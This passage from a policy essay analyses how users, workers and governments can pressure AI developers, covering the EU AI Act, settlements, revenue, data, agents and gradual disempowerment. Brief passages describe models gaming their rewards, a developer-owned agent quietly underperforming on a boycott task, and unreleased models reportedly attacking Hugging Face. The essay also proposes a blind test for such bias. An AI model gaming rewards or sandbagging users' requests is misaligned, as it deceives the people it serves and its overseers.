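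How much people can use Article 86 now depends on more than its start date. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for these high-risk systems, possibly until December 2027. Where a delay applies, an employer could argue that it doesn't have to give an explanation until the rules for its system take effect. Article 85 is the safer basis for a complaint today.

The rights in Articles 85 and 86 of the EU AI Act give ordinary chatbot users little control. Article 86 does not cover a refusal to answer a question or the retirement of a favourite model. Users can complain under Article 85 only if the company may have broken the Act, and the Act does not prohibit a developer from making its chatbot colder. However, approved consumer bodies can bring representative actions over breaches of the Act that harm consumers.

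### A court agreement that bound future models

In October 2023, music publishers including Concord and Universal sued Anthropic in the United States, alleging that Claude reproduced their lyrics, such as those of Katy Perry's "Roar", without permission. In January 2025 a federal judge approved an agreement on part of the dispute. Anthropic had to keep the filters that stopped Claude from reproducing the publishers' lyrics, and apply similar ones to new models and products. If the publishers reported that the filters were failing, Anthropic had to investigate promptly, and the judge could step in if the two sides disagreed.

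Anthropic already had these filters when it signed, so the agreement mainly stopped it from removing them on its own. The agreement is a useful model for other groups because it covered future versions of Claude and set out what to do when the filters failed. The publishers could also check compliance by asking Claude for a song, without seeing its code or training data.

But the publishers won a limit only on what Claude could say. They had also asked the judge to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics while the case continued, and in March 2025 the judge refused. They had advantages that most users lack, including money, experienced lawyers and copyrights in specific songs. The #keep4o campaigners could show that they had lost something important to them, but it is much harder to identify a legal right to keep using a particular model.

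### Making a concession last

However a group wins a concession, it still has to stop the company from taking it back. Concessions commonly take six forms, which differ in who can enforce them.

| Form | Example | Who can enforce it | How it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Altman's promise of "plenty of notice" before removing GPT-4o | Usually nobody, though a consumer regulator may act if it misled customers | The company changes its mind |
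| Model specification | OpenAI's Model Spec | Usually nobody, though outsiders can test the model and publicise breaches | The company edits the text or doesn't follow it |
| Contract clause | The surveillance limits in OpenAI's Pentagon contract | Normally only the parties | The parties amend the contract or it ends |
| Collective agreement | The Hollywood writers' AI terms | The union, usually through arbitration | It expires, or the union accepts weaker terms |
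| Settlement | Idaho's 2017 agreement to replace its Medicaid formula | The people who sued, through the court if it keeps authority over the deal | It expires, or a judge changes it |
| Statute | The AI Act | Regulators and courts, and sometimes the people affected | Lawmakers amend, delay or repeal it |

Promises and specifications are quick to obtain, but the company judges its own compliance with them. A group can strengthen them by getting a customer to copy them into a contract. For example, a university that buys ChatGPT for its students could require six months' notice before OpenAI removes a model, with a refund if OpenAI gives less. If the university paid $20 a month for each of 10,000 students and got 15 days' notice instead of 180, a refund for the missing 165 days would be about $1.1 million. Students couldn't enforce the clause themselves, but they could press the university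 to do so.

That dependence is a serious weakness when a clause protects people other than the customer. The Pentagon can enforce its contract with OpenAI, but the Americans whom the surveillance terms are supposed to protect probably can't, and neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has much reason to sue on their behalf.

With a collective agreement, a union can watch for breaches and bring a dispute without having to gather supporters again each time. Platform workers may first have to establish that they are employees. A Dutch court ruled that Uber's drivers were employees, but Uber appealed, and questions from the case went to the country's Supreme Court, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam court rules in favour of employee status Uber*.

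Settlements can also be slow. Idaho was still delaying eight years after its agreement. That was a poor result for people who needed care in the meantime, but they could return to court. The #keep4o campaigners didn't have that option when OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

A statute protects people who never joined the campaign, including future users. But it is usually the hardest of the six to win, and governments may put it into effect late or enforce it badly. A group that can already get a contract or settlement has little reason to wait for a statute, unless accepting would mean giving up the right to seek more.

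### Cost, delay and rules fixed too early

Legal action is expensive, especially when a group needs economists or engineers as well as lawyers. Lawyers or outside funders may cover the costs in return for a share of any money recovered, but they may then prefer a cash settlement to a longer case over the rule. Members should agree at the start on which changes they won't give up for money and who can accept an offer.

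A vague claim can also fail after a group has spent a good deal on it. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2023) quote a Dutch court that declined to hold two Facebook companies jointly responsible for processing users' data. The foundation that sued had not shown clearly enough which processing it meant, or how each company had decided the purpose and methods of that processing. It therefore helps to work out who controls a rule before filing a claim, even if several companies share a name.

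Delay is an even bigger problem in disputes over AI. The French drivers complained in 2020, and the largest fine came six years later, with an appeal still ahead. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for about 21 months in total. A lawsuit over one model could outlast it, so a group should usually challenge the practice behind the decision, such as retiring models without adequate notice. The group can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues, though a judge will want strong evidence before granting one.

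Companies and some regulators also worry about setting binding rules before anyone understands the technology. The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and lawmakers later had to add rules for general-purpose models. Metikoš points out that the draft also lacked a right to an explanation for affected people, which lawmakers later added as Article 86. The GDPR has also aged badly in one respect, because its focus on decisions made entirely by software is a poor fit when people and software decide together.

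Those are good reasons to write laws carefully, but waiting also has a drawback, because a company's own rules become harder to change once its customers and business partners depend on them. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of acting early by regulating procedures, such as notice, reasons and review by someone who can reverse a decision, and by setting a date to reconsider the details. For example, requiring OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available would have been a mistake if the model proved dangerous for some users, but requiring six months' notice would still have let OpenAI retire it.

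## How more capable AI changes each form of pressure

A law requiring six months' notice would bind a developer even if the developer no longer needed its users' money, data or work. Most other kinds of pressure would have little effect on such a company. The worry that AI progress is producing companies like this rests on three premises:

1. A group can put pressure on a developer only through something the developer needs: revenue, data, work, reputation or legal permission.
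2. More capable AI reduces the developer's need for some of these things.
3. When a developer needs something less, the people who supply it have less leverage.

The argument leaves out persuasion. A developer sometimes changes a rule because its critics are right. Anthropic even has a legal duty to listen, in a sense, because as a public benefit corporation it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over that balance. Users who buy shares can't expect to outvote management either, because a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

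### Revenue comes mostly from businesses

PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, put the business share of Anthropic's revenue at 80% in June and counted more than 1,000 customers paying over $1 million a year. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* includes a forecast that 5.4% of US internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT. OpenAI relies more on consumers, but businesses supplied over half of its revenue in the third quarter. Governments matter less as customers. The Pentagon contract that drew more people into the QuitGPT boycott was worth up to $200 million, or about 0.4% of OpenAI's annualised revenue in November.

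*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, or a profit of about $1.8 billion. If businesses still supplied 80% of revenue, they could wipe out that profit by cutting their spending by about 14%, while consumers would have to cut theirs by 55%. Both percentages are too low, because Anthropic would need less computing power if it had fewer customers to serve, but the gap between them matters more than their exact values.

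Businesses do threaten to leave. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), one chief executive called the risk of companies switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". But that complaint was about price, and a company that switches to save money doesn't help a user who objects to surveillance unless its staff or customers persuade it to care about surveillance too.

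The second premise is wrong for revenue. More capable models have increased developers' need for income, though each group of consumers supplies a smaller part of it. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, which is about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

The companies that supply computing power have gained leverage. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing power, and that all three resell Anthropic's models. Marciniak warns that several competing models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. Someone who switches from Gemini to Claude to protest against Google may therefore still send Google some money.

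### Data that developers can make themselves

Developers have two substitutes for data from users. One is synthetic data, which is text written by other models. It made up about 40% of the main training mix for Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024. The other is automated feedback, which works even if every user has switched off data sharing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and gets a reward for passing a test, such as writing code that runs correctly. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes this as one of the techniques behind the recent rapid gains.

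Automated feedback works best where a program can recognise a good answer, such as a correct proof. A program can't easily tell whether a reply comforted someone who was grieving. Mills reports that more capable models get better at gaming their rewards, so developers still need people to notice when bad work gets a high score. In 2025 Anthropic also began asking Claude's consumer users to let it train on their chats and keep the data for up to five years, which suggests that it still finds those chats useful.

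Vincent and colleagues point out that human data can also be used to test models. To test a powerful model properly, outsiders need information that the model has never seen, and they have to keep it private until the test. A hospital association with unpublished records of drug errors could offer such a test on condition that the developer publishes the results. Specialists may lose this advantage in some fields, since Vincent and colleagues also expect AI to lower the value of work that requires rare training. Strikes that withhold ordinary conversations will probably become less effective, while groups with scarce, recent or private records will probably keep their leverage for longer.

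### A lab that needs fewer people

Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In an earlier post on the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The research figure comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. The code figure also overstates how far Claude has replaced engineers, who now spend more of their time directing and reviewing. Even so, the research share rose quickly, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI.

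Automation can leave staff with much of their leverage until AI takes over the last essential task. Suppose 1,000 researchers do all the work at a lab, and AI then takes over everything except checking the results, which requires 100 people. If the lab can't release a model without those checks, a walkout by the 100 would block a release just as a walkout by all 1,000 would have before. It would also be easier to organise, because small groups suffer less from Olson's collective action problem. Once AI can do the checking too, a walkout would no longer stop any of the lab's work.

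Lab employees may therefore have more leverage in the next few years than ever before, and then lose most of it quickly. Nobody can reliably predict when that would happen, but the possibility gives employees a reason to ask now for protections that would outlast their leverage, such as a guaranteed right to report safety problems to a regulator.

By contrast, a better chatbot can't drive a car or deliver a meal, so strikes by drivers and couriers will keep their force until robots or driverless vehicles can do the work at a similar price.

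### Reputation and legal permission

A company whose products could do more damage needs more trust from regulators, investors and large customers. Mills reports that OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Public concern was probably only one of the reasons for these decisions. Complaints that a new model is colder than the old one threaten a developer much less, because they won't alarm a regulator or a bank. Concern for reputation will probably continue to put strong pressure on developers over safety but little over matters of taste.

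Legal permission can matter even when a developer already has everything it wants from a group. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, so authors could not have got them back by withholding new ones. They sued instead, and in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, but did not have to retrain its models.

But the state controls legal permission, and its aims may differ from the users'. After the dispute over military uses of Claude, the Pentagon carried out its threat to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government was punishing Anthropic for a rule that many people who joined QuitGPT admired. A US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision in September 2026, although a court in California had found a parallel one unconstitutional. Anthropic lists its conflict with the Trump administration among the risks to investors,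 according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026).

The argument overlooks that more capable AI has also created a need for land, electricity and water. Marciniak describes a new policy from Ireland's energy regulator on connecting data centres to the grid, and a Chilean court ruling that required officials to consider climate effects when they assessed a data centre planned for Cerrillos, in Santiago. People who live near a proposed site can delay a data centre that a developer badly wants. But they usually bargain over bills, noise and water, and would find it harder to turn a planning objection into a rule about what a chatbot does.

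### Models with no customers

More than two dozen sources told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than those they sell. The companies have struggled to make these models safe enough to release. Employees and outside researchers are debating whether future frontier models should stay inside the companies, and whether to train new ones at all.

People outside a company can't boycott a model that the company keeps for internal use. The model has no outside users, so L, the value of keeping them, is zero, and the developer benefits from using the model for research. Outsiders also can't send it test prompts, compare versions or appeal its decisions, and they may not know that it exists. A published specification may not cover it either. For example, Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution for its general-access models.

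An unreleased model can still harm outsiders. Mills attributes the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models, to unreleased AI models. The people whose systems such a model attacks are affected non-users in the strictest sense, because they couldn't have opened an account to use it.

Customers can still apply pressure indirectly. Revenue from the developer's public products partly funds the internal model, so customers could boycott those products. Some people also expect companies to sell what the internal models produce, for example in science or mathematics, and buyers could set conditions. But customers first have to find out what the model is doing, and for that they depend on employees, auditors and regulators.

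Developers have a good safety reason not to release a model they can't control, so demanding public access would often be a mistake. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It would be more sensible to demand that developers disclose which models they use internally, what those models may do without approval, and every serious incident.

### Rivals, open models and AI agents

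Competition helps users because open-weight models are some months behind the best public ones, so a person who switches to one loses a few months of progress and keeps most of the service. For a user who only wants help with letters and recipes, an open model may already be good enough, and further progress at the leading labs won't make it harder to leave. Users would lose some of this advantage if companies stopped releasing open models, or if the leading labs kept their best models to themselves and moved much further ahead.

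AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps on a person's behalf, can also make collective action cheaper. They could:

- send the same 200 test prompts to a chatbot every night and report any change
- turn a member's records into an appeal that cites the right rule
- group thousands of complaints by their likely cause
- export a user's data, open an account with a rival and cancel the old subscription

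In the earlier game, users left without protesting when a protest would have reduced their payoff by 0.8. If AI agents shrink that reduction to 0.1, a successful protest leaves users with 0.9, so they protest first, and the developer finds out what they want before it loses them.

Agents could also help people leave a service together. Each member could tell an agent to cancel once 100,000 others have given the same instruction, so that nobody gives up the service for a boycott that never happens. People who didn't join would still benefit if the boycott succeeded, so Olson's problem would remain. But the developer would face actual cancellations all at once, whereas QuitGPT could mostly offer unverified pledges.

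Appeals that are easy to file are weaker evidence that users care about a rule. If an appeal takes twenty minutes, 1,000 appeals come from 1,000 people who cared enough to spend the time. If an agent can file one in a second, the same number may come from people who barely noticed the rule, so the developer has less reason to pay attention. Members could partly restore that evidence by doing something that still takes money or effort, such as paying a deposit or turning up in person.

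Companies can also refuse to deal with other companies' agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its agent from shopping through customers' Amazon accounts. If companies can lawfully block any agent they choose, users will need a company's permission to automate their complaints against it.

### When the developer owns the agent

The most convenient agent for many ChatGPT users will be one that OpenAI provides. If they ask it to organise a boycott of OpenAI, OpenAI has a reason to prefer that it does the job badly. Without refusing, the agent could write a slightly duller letter, recommend waiting for the next update, or fail to mention a deadline, and users would have trouble noticing.

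A group can test whether an agent favours its own developer by asking it for 200 letters about the same invented fault, half addressed to that developer and half to a rival. People would then rate how persuasive each letter is, with the company names covered. A clear gap between the two sets of ratings would be strong evidence of bias. The test wouldn't reveal whether the developer reads the group's plans, so organisers should do sensitive work with a rival's agent or an open-weight model running on their own computers.

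Agents can also increase lock-in. A chatbot remembers facts about a person, whereas an agent may also store passwords, payment details and instructions that took months to get right. Marciniak describes the same problem in companies, which adapt their data, workflows, security and staff skills to one supplier. Suppose leaving is worth 0.3 to a user at first, and each month of memory reduces that value by 0.02. After 15 months, leaving is worth nothing, and the developer can safely ignore the user's protests. A good export tool would slow or stop that decline, so agents may make leaving easier or harder depending on who controls the memory.

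### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Contractors for a pro-repeal campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted more than 8.5 million, many under the names of real people who had not consented. The attorney general did not find that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. A 19-year-old student had used software to submit, under invented names, more than 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality.

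The commission repealed the rule that December. It might well have done so anyway, but the fakes made it easy to dismiss the roughly four million real comments. Many of the fakes repeated the same phrases, which helped researchers spot them. A language model can now give every invented person a different story and style, so a search for copied text would find far fewer fakes.

A campaign can protect itself by making its supporters easy to check. For example, it could let an independent auditor contact 400 randomly chosen signatories. If 380 confirm that they signed, the share of all signatures that are genuine is probably between 93% and 97%, allowing for sampling error, though people who don't reply make the result less certain. This takes far less work than verifying everybody, and supporters don't have to publish their names. Random invitations and lists of eligible voters also make flooding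 much harder.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Some researchers fear that people will lose influence over economies, cultures and states as well as AI companies. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without an AI system ever seizing power. These institutions have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, create and take part. As AI replaces people in these roles, the paper argues, institutions have less reason to serve them. A government that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less incentive to represent them, and AI may also make it harder for citizens to organise against it. Losing influence in one area then weakens people's influence in the others.

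Mowshowitz writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that ordinary people's influence rests partly on the threat to withhold their labor, and that the system won't need that labor later.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that people can lose their wages without losing their power, because they would still own companies and land and could tax whatever AI systems earn. Davidson thinks it is more likely that a few owners, executives and officials end up with nearly all the power. In what Davidson calls rough notes, he guesses that if developers make AI do what people intend, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. A gradual process would also give people time to understand the problem and respond.

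*Also very rough response*, a thread of replies to Davidson, questions whether owning or governing something on paper means controlling it. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has little say over them. People who live on investments also depend heavily on the state to protect their property. A worker who loses savings to a thief can earn more, but a pensioner who loses a pension may have nothing. Another participant answers that Britain's kings lost their power through rebellion and the threat of it, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

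A different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) is that these scenarios treat the public as onlookers. People facing disruptive technology have repeatedly organised against it, from the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to Hollywood's writers. Many of the workers whom AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička therefore expects conflict and reversals, with results that differ by country, and criticises the assumption that AI-equipped security forces would hold off a revolt.

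This is a good reason to doubt any smooth forecast, but resistance doesn't always succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived. The writers won because the studios still needed them to write scripts, and that may change if the disempowerment argument is right.

The dispute between Davidson and Kulveit makes little difference to someone trying to change a rule. If fifty executives control the leading AI systems and no longer need the public, an ordinary user has about as little leverage as if the systems controlled themselves. Davidson's more useful point for users is that if they lose leverage slowly, they have time to use what remains to secure legal rights.

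### Whether votes keep their force

A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. In the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats won both houses of the US Congress by wide margins, and candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills they blamed on data centres. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer, an AI policy publication, found that AI industry campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. It judged strong AI laws much more likely, although they would still need President Trump's signature.

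The industry's money did not get it the result it wanted, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to regulate it. But Transformer also concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats may have won for other reasons, and the new members don't take their seats until January. The election also can't show what would happen if labour lost its value, because most voters of working age still had jobs and the government still relied on their taxes.

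Most people over 70 in rich democracies no longer work, yet politicians are notoriously afraid to cut their pensions. This suggests that people can keep political power without supplying labour. However, these countries still depend on other people's work, and those workers expect to retire too.

Governments funded by oil provide another test, because they need less from their citizens. In a 2001 study of 113 countries, the political scientist Michael Ross found that those relying more on oil tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a longer period, reported in 2011 that they found no such effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil, and it has remained one. If AI income works like oil income, countries that have strong institutions before it arrives may be much safer than those that try to build them afterwards.

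Laws and votes are likely to stay effective longer than strikes and boycotts, but they need a state that is willing and able to enforce its decisions. A government that runs its army, tax office and courts on one company's models may hesitate to punish that company. It could keep its freedom to act by using several suppliers and staying able to switch between them.

The judgements in this table are forecasts. They assume that AI keeps improving quickly and that no government halts its development.

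| Method | What it depends on | Likely direction | Evidence that would change the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | A duty to answer, and reviewers who can change something | Easier to file, but easier to ignore in bulk | Developers change rules after batches of similar appeals |
| Helping to write the rules | The developer's wish for public approval, and proof that participants are real | Open forms weaken; random invitations and verified ballots hold up better | A leading developer accepts a binding public vote |
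| Public protest | Reputation with customers, staff, investors and regulators | Steady on safety, weaker on taste | Protest alone reverses a decision that a developer had planned carefully |
| Leaving together | Consumer revenue and good substitutes | Easier to organise, but weaker unless businesses join | Consumers supply a growing share of revenue, or the best models stay internal |
| Withholding ordinary data | The need for fresh human data | Weaker | Models trained mainly on synthetic data fall behind |
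| Withholding specialised data | Scarce, recent or private records | Holds for longer | Models match specialists without using their records |
| Altering data | Training on data that outsiders can reach | Uncertain for chatbots, since small groups can plant a signal but developers can filter it out | A group changes how a leading chatbot treats everyone |
| Strikes by drivers and couriers | Physical work that machines can't do cheaply | Steady, then weaker | Robots or driverless vehicles take over most deliveries |
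| Refusal by lab staff | Researchers whom AI can't replace | May strengthen, then weaken quickly | A lab builds a leading model with very few researchers |
| Delaying data centres | Local control of land, power and water | Stronger while construction continues | Developers move to places where residents have no say |
| Courts and regulators | A state willing and able to enforce the law | The most durable, if the law covers internal models | Developers treat fines as a routine cost, or governments depend on them too much to act |
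| Elections | Fair votes, and lawmakers who act on them | Strong for now; uncertain if labour loses most of its value | Congress passes or abandons binding AI laws after January 2027 |
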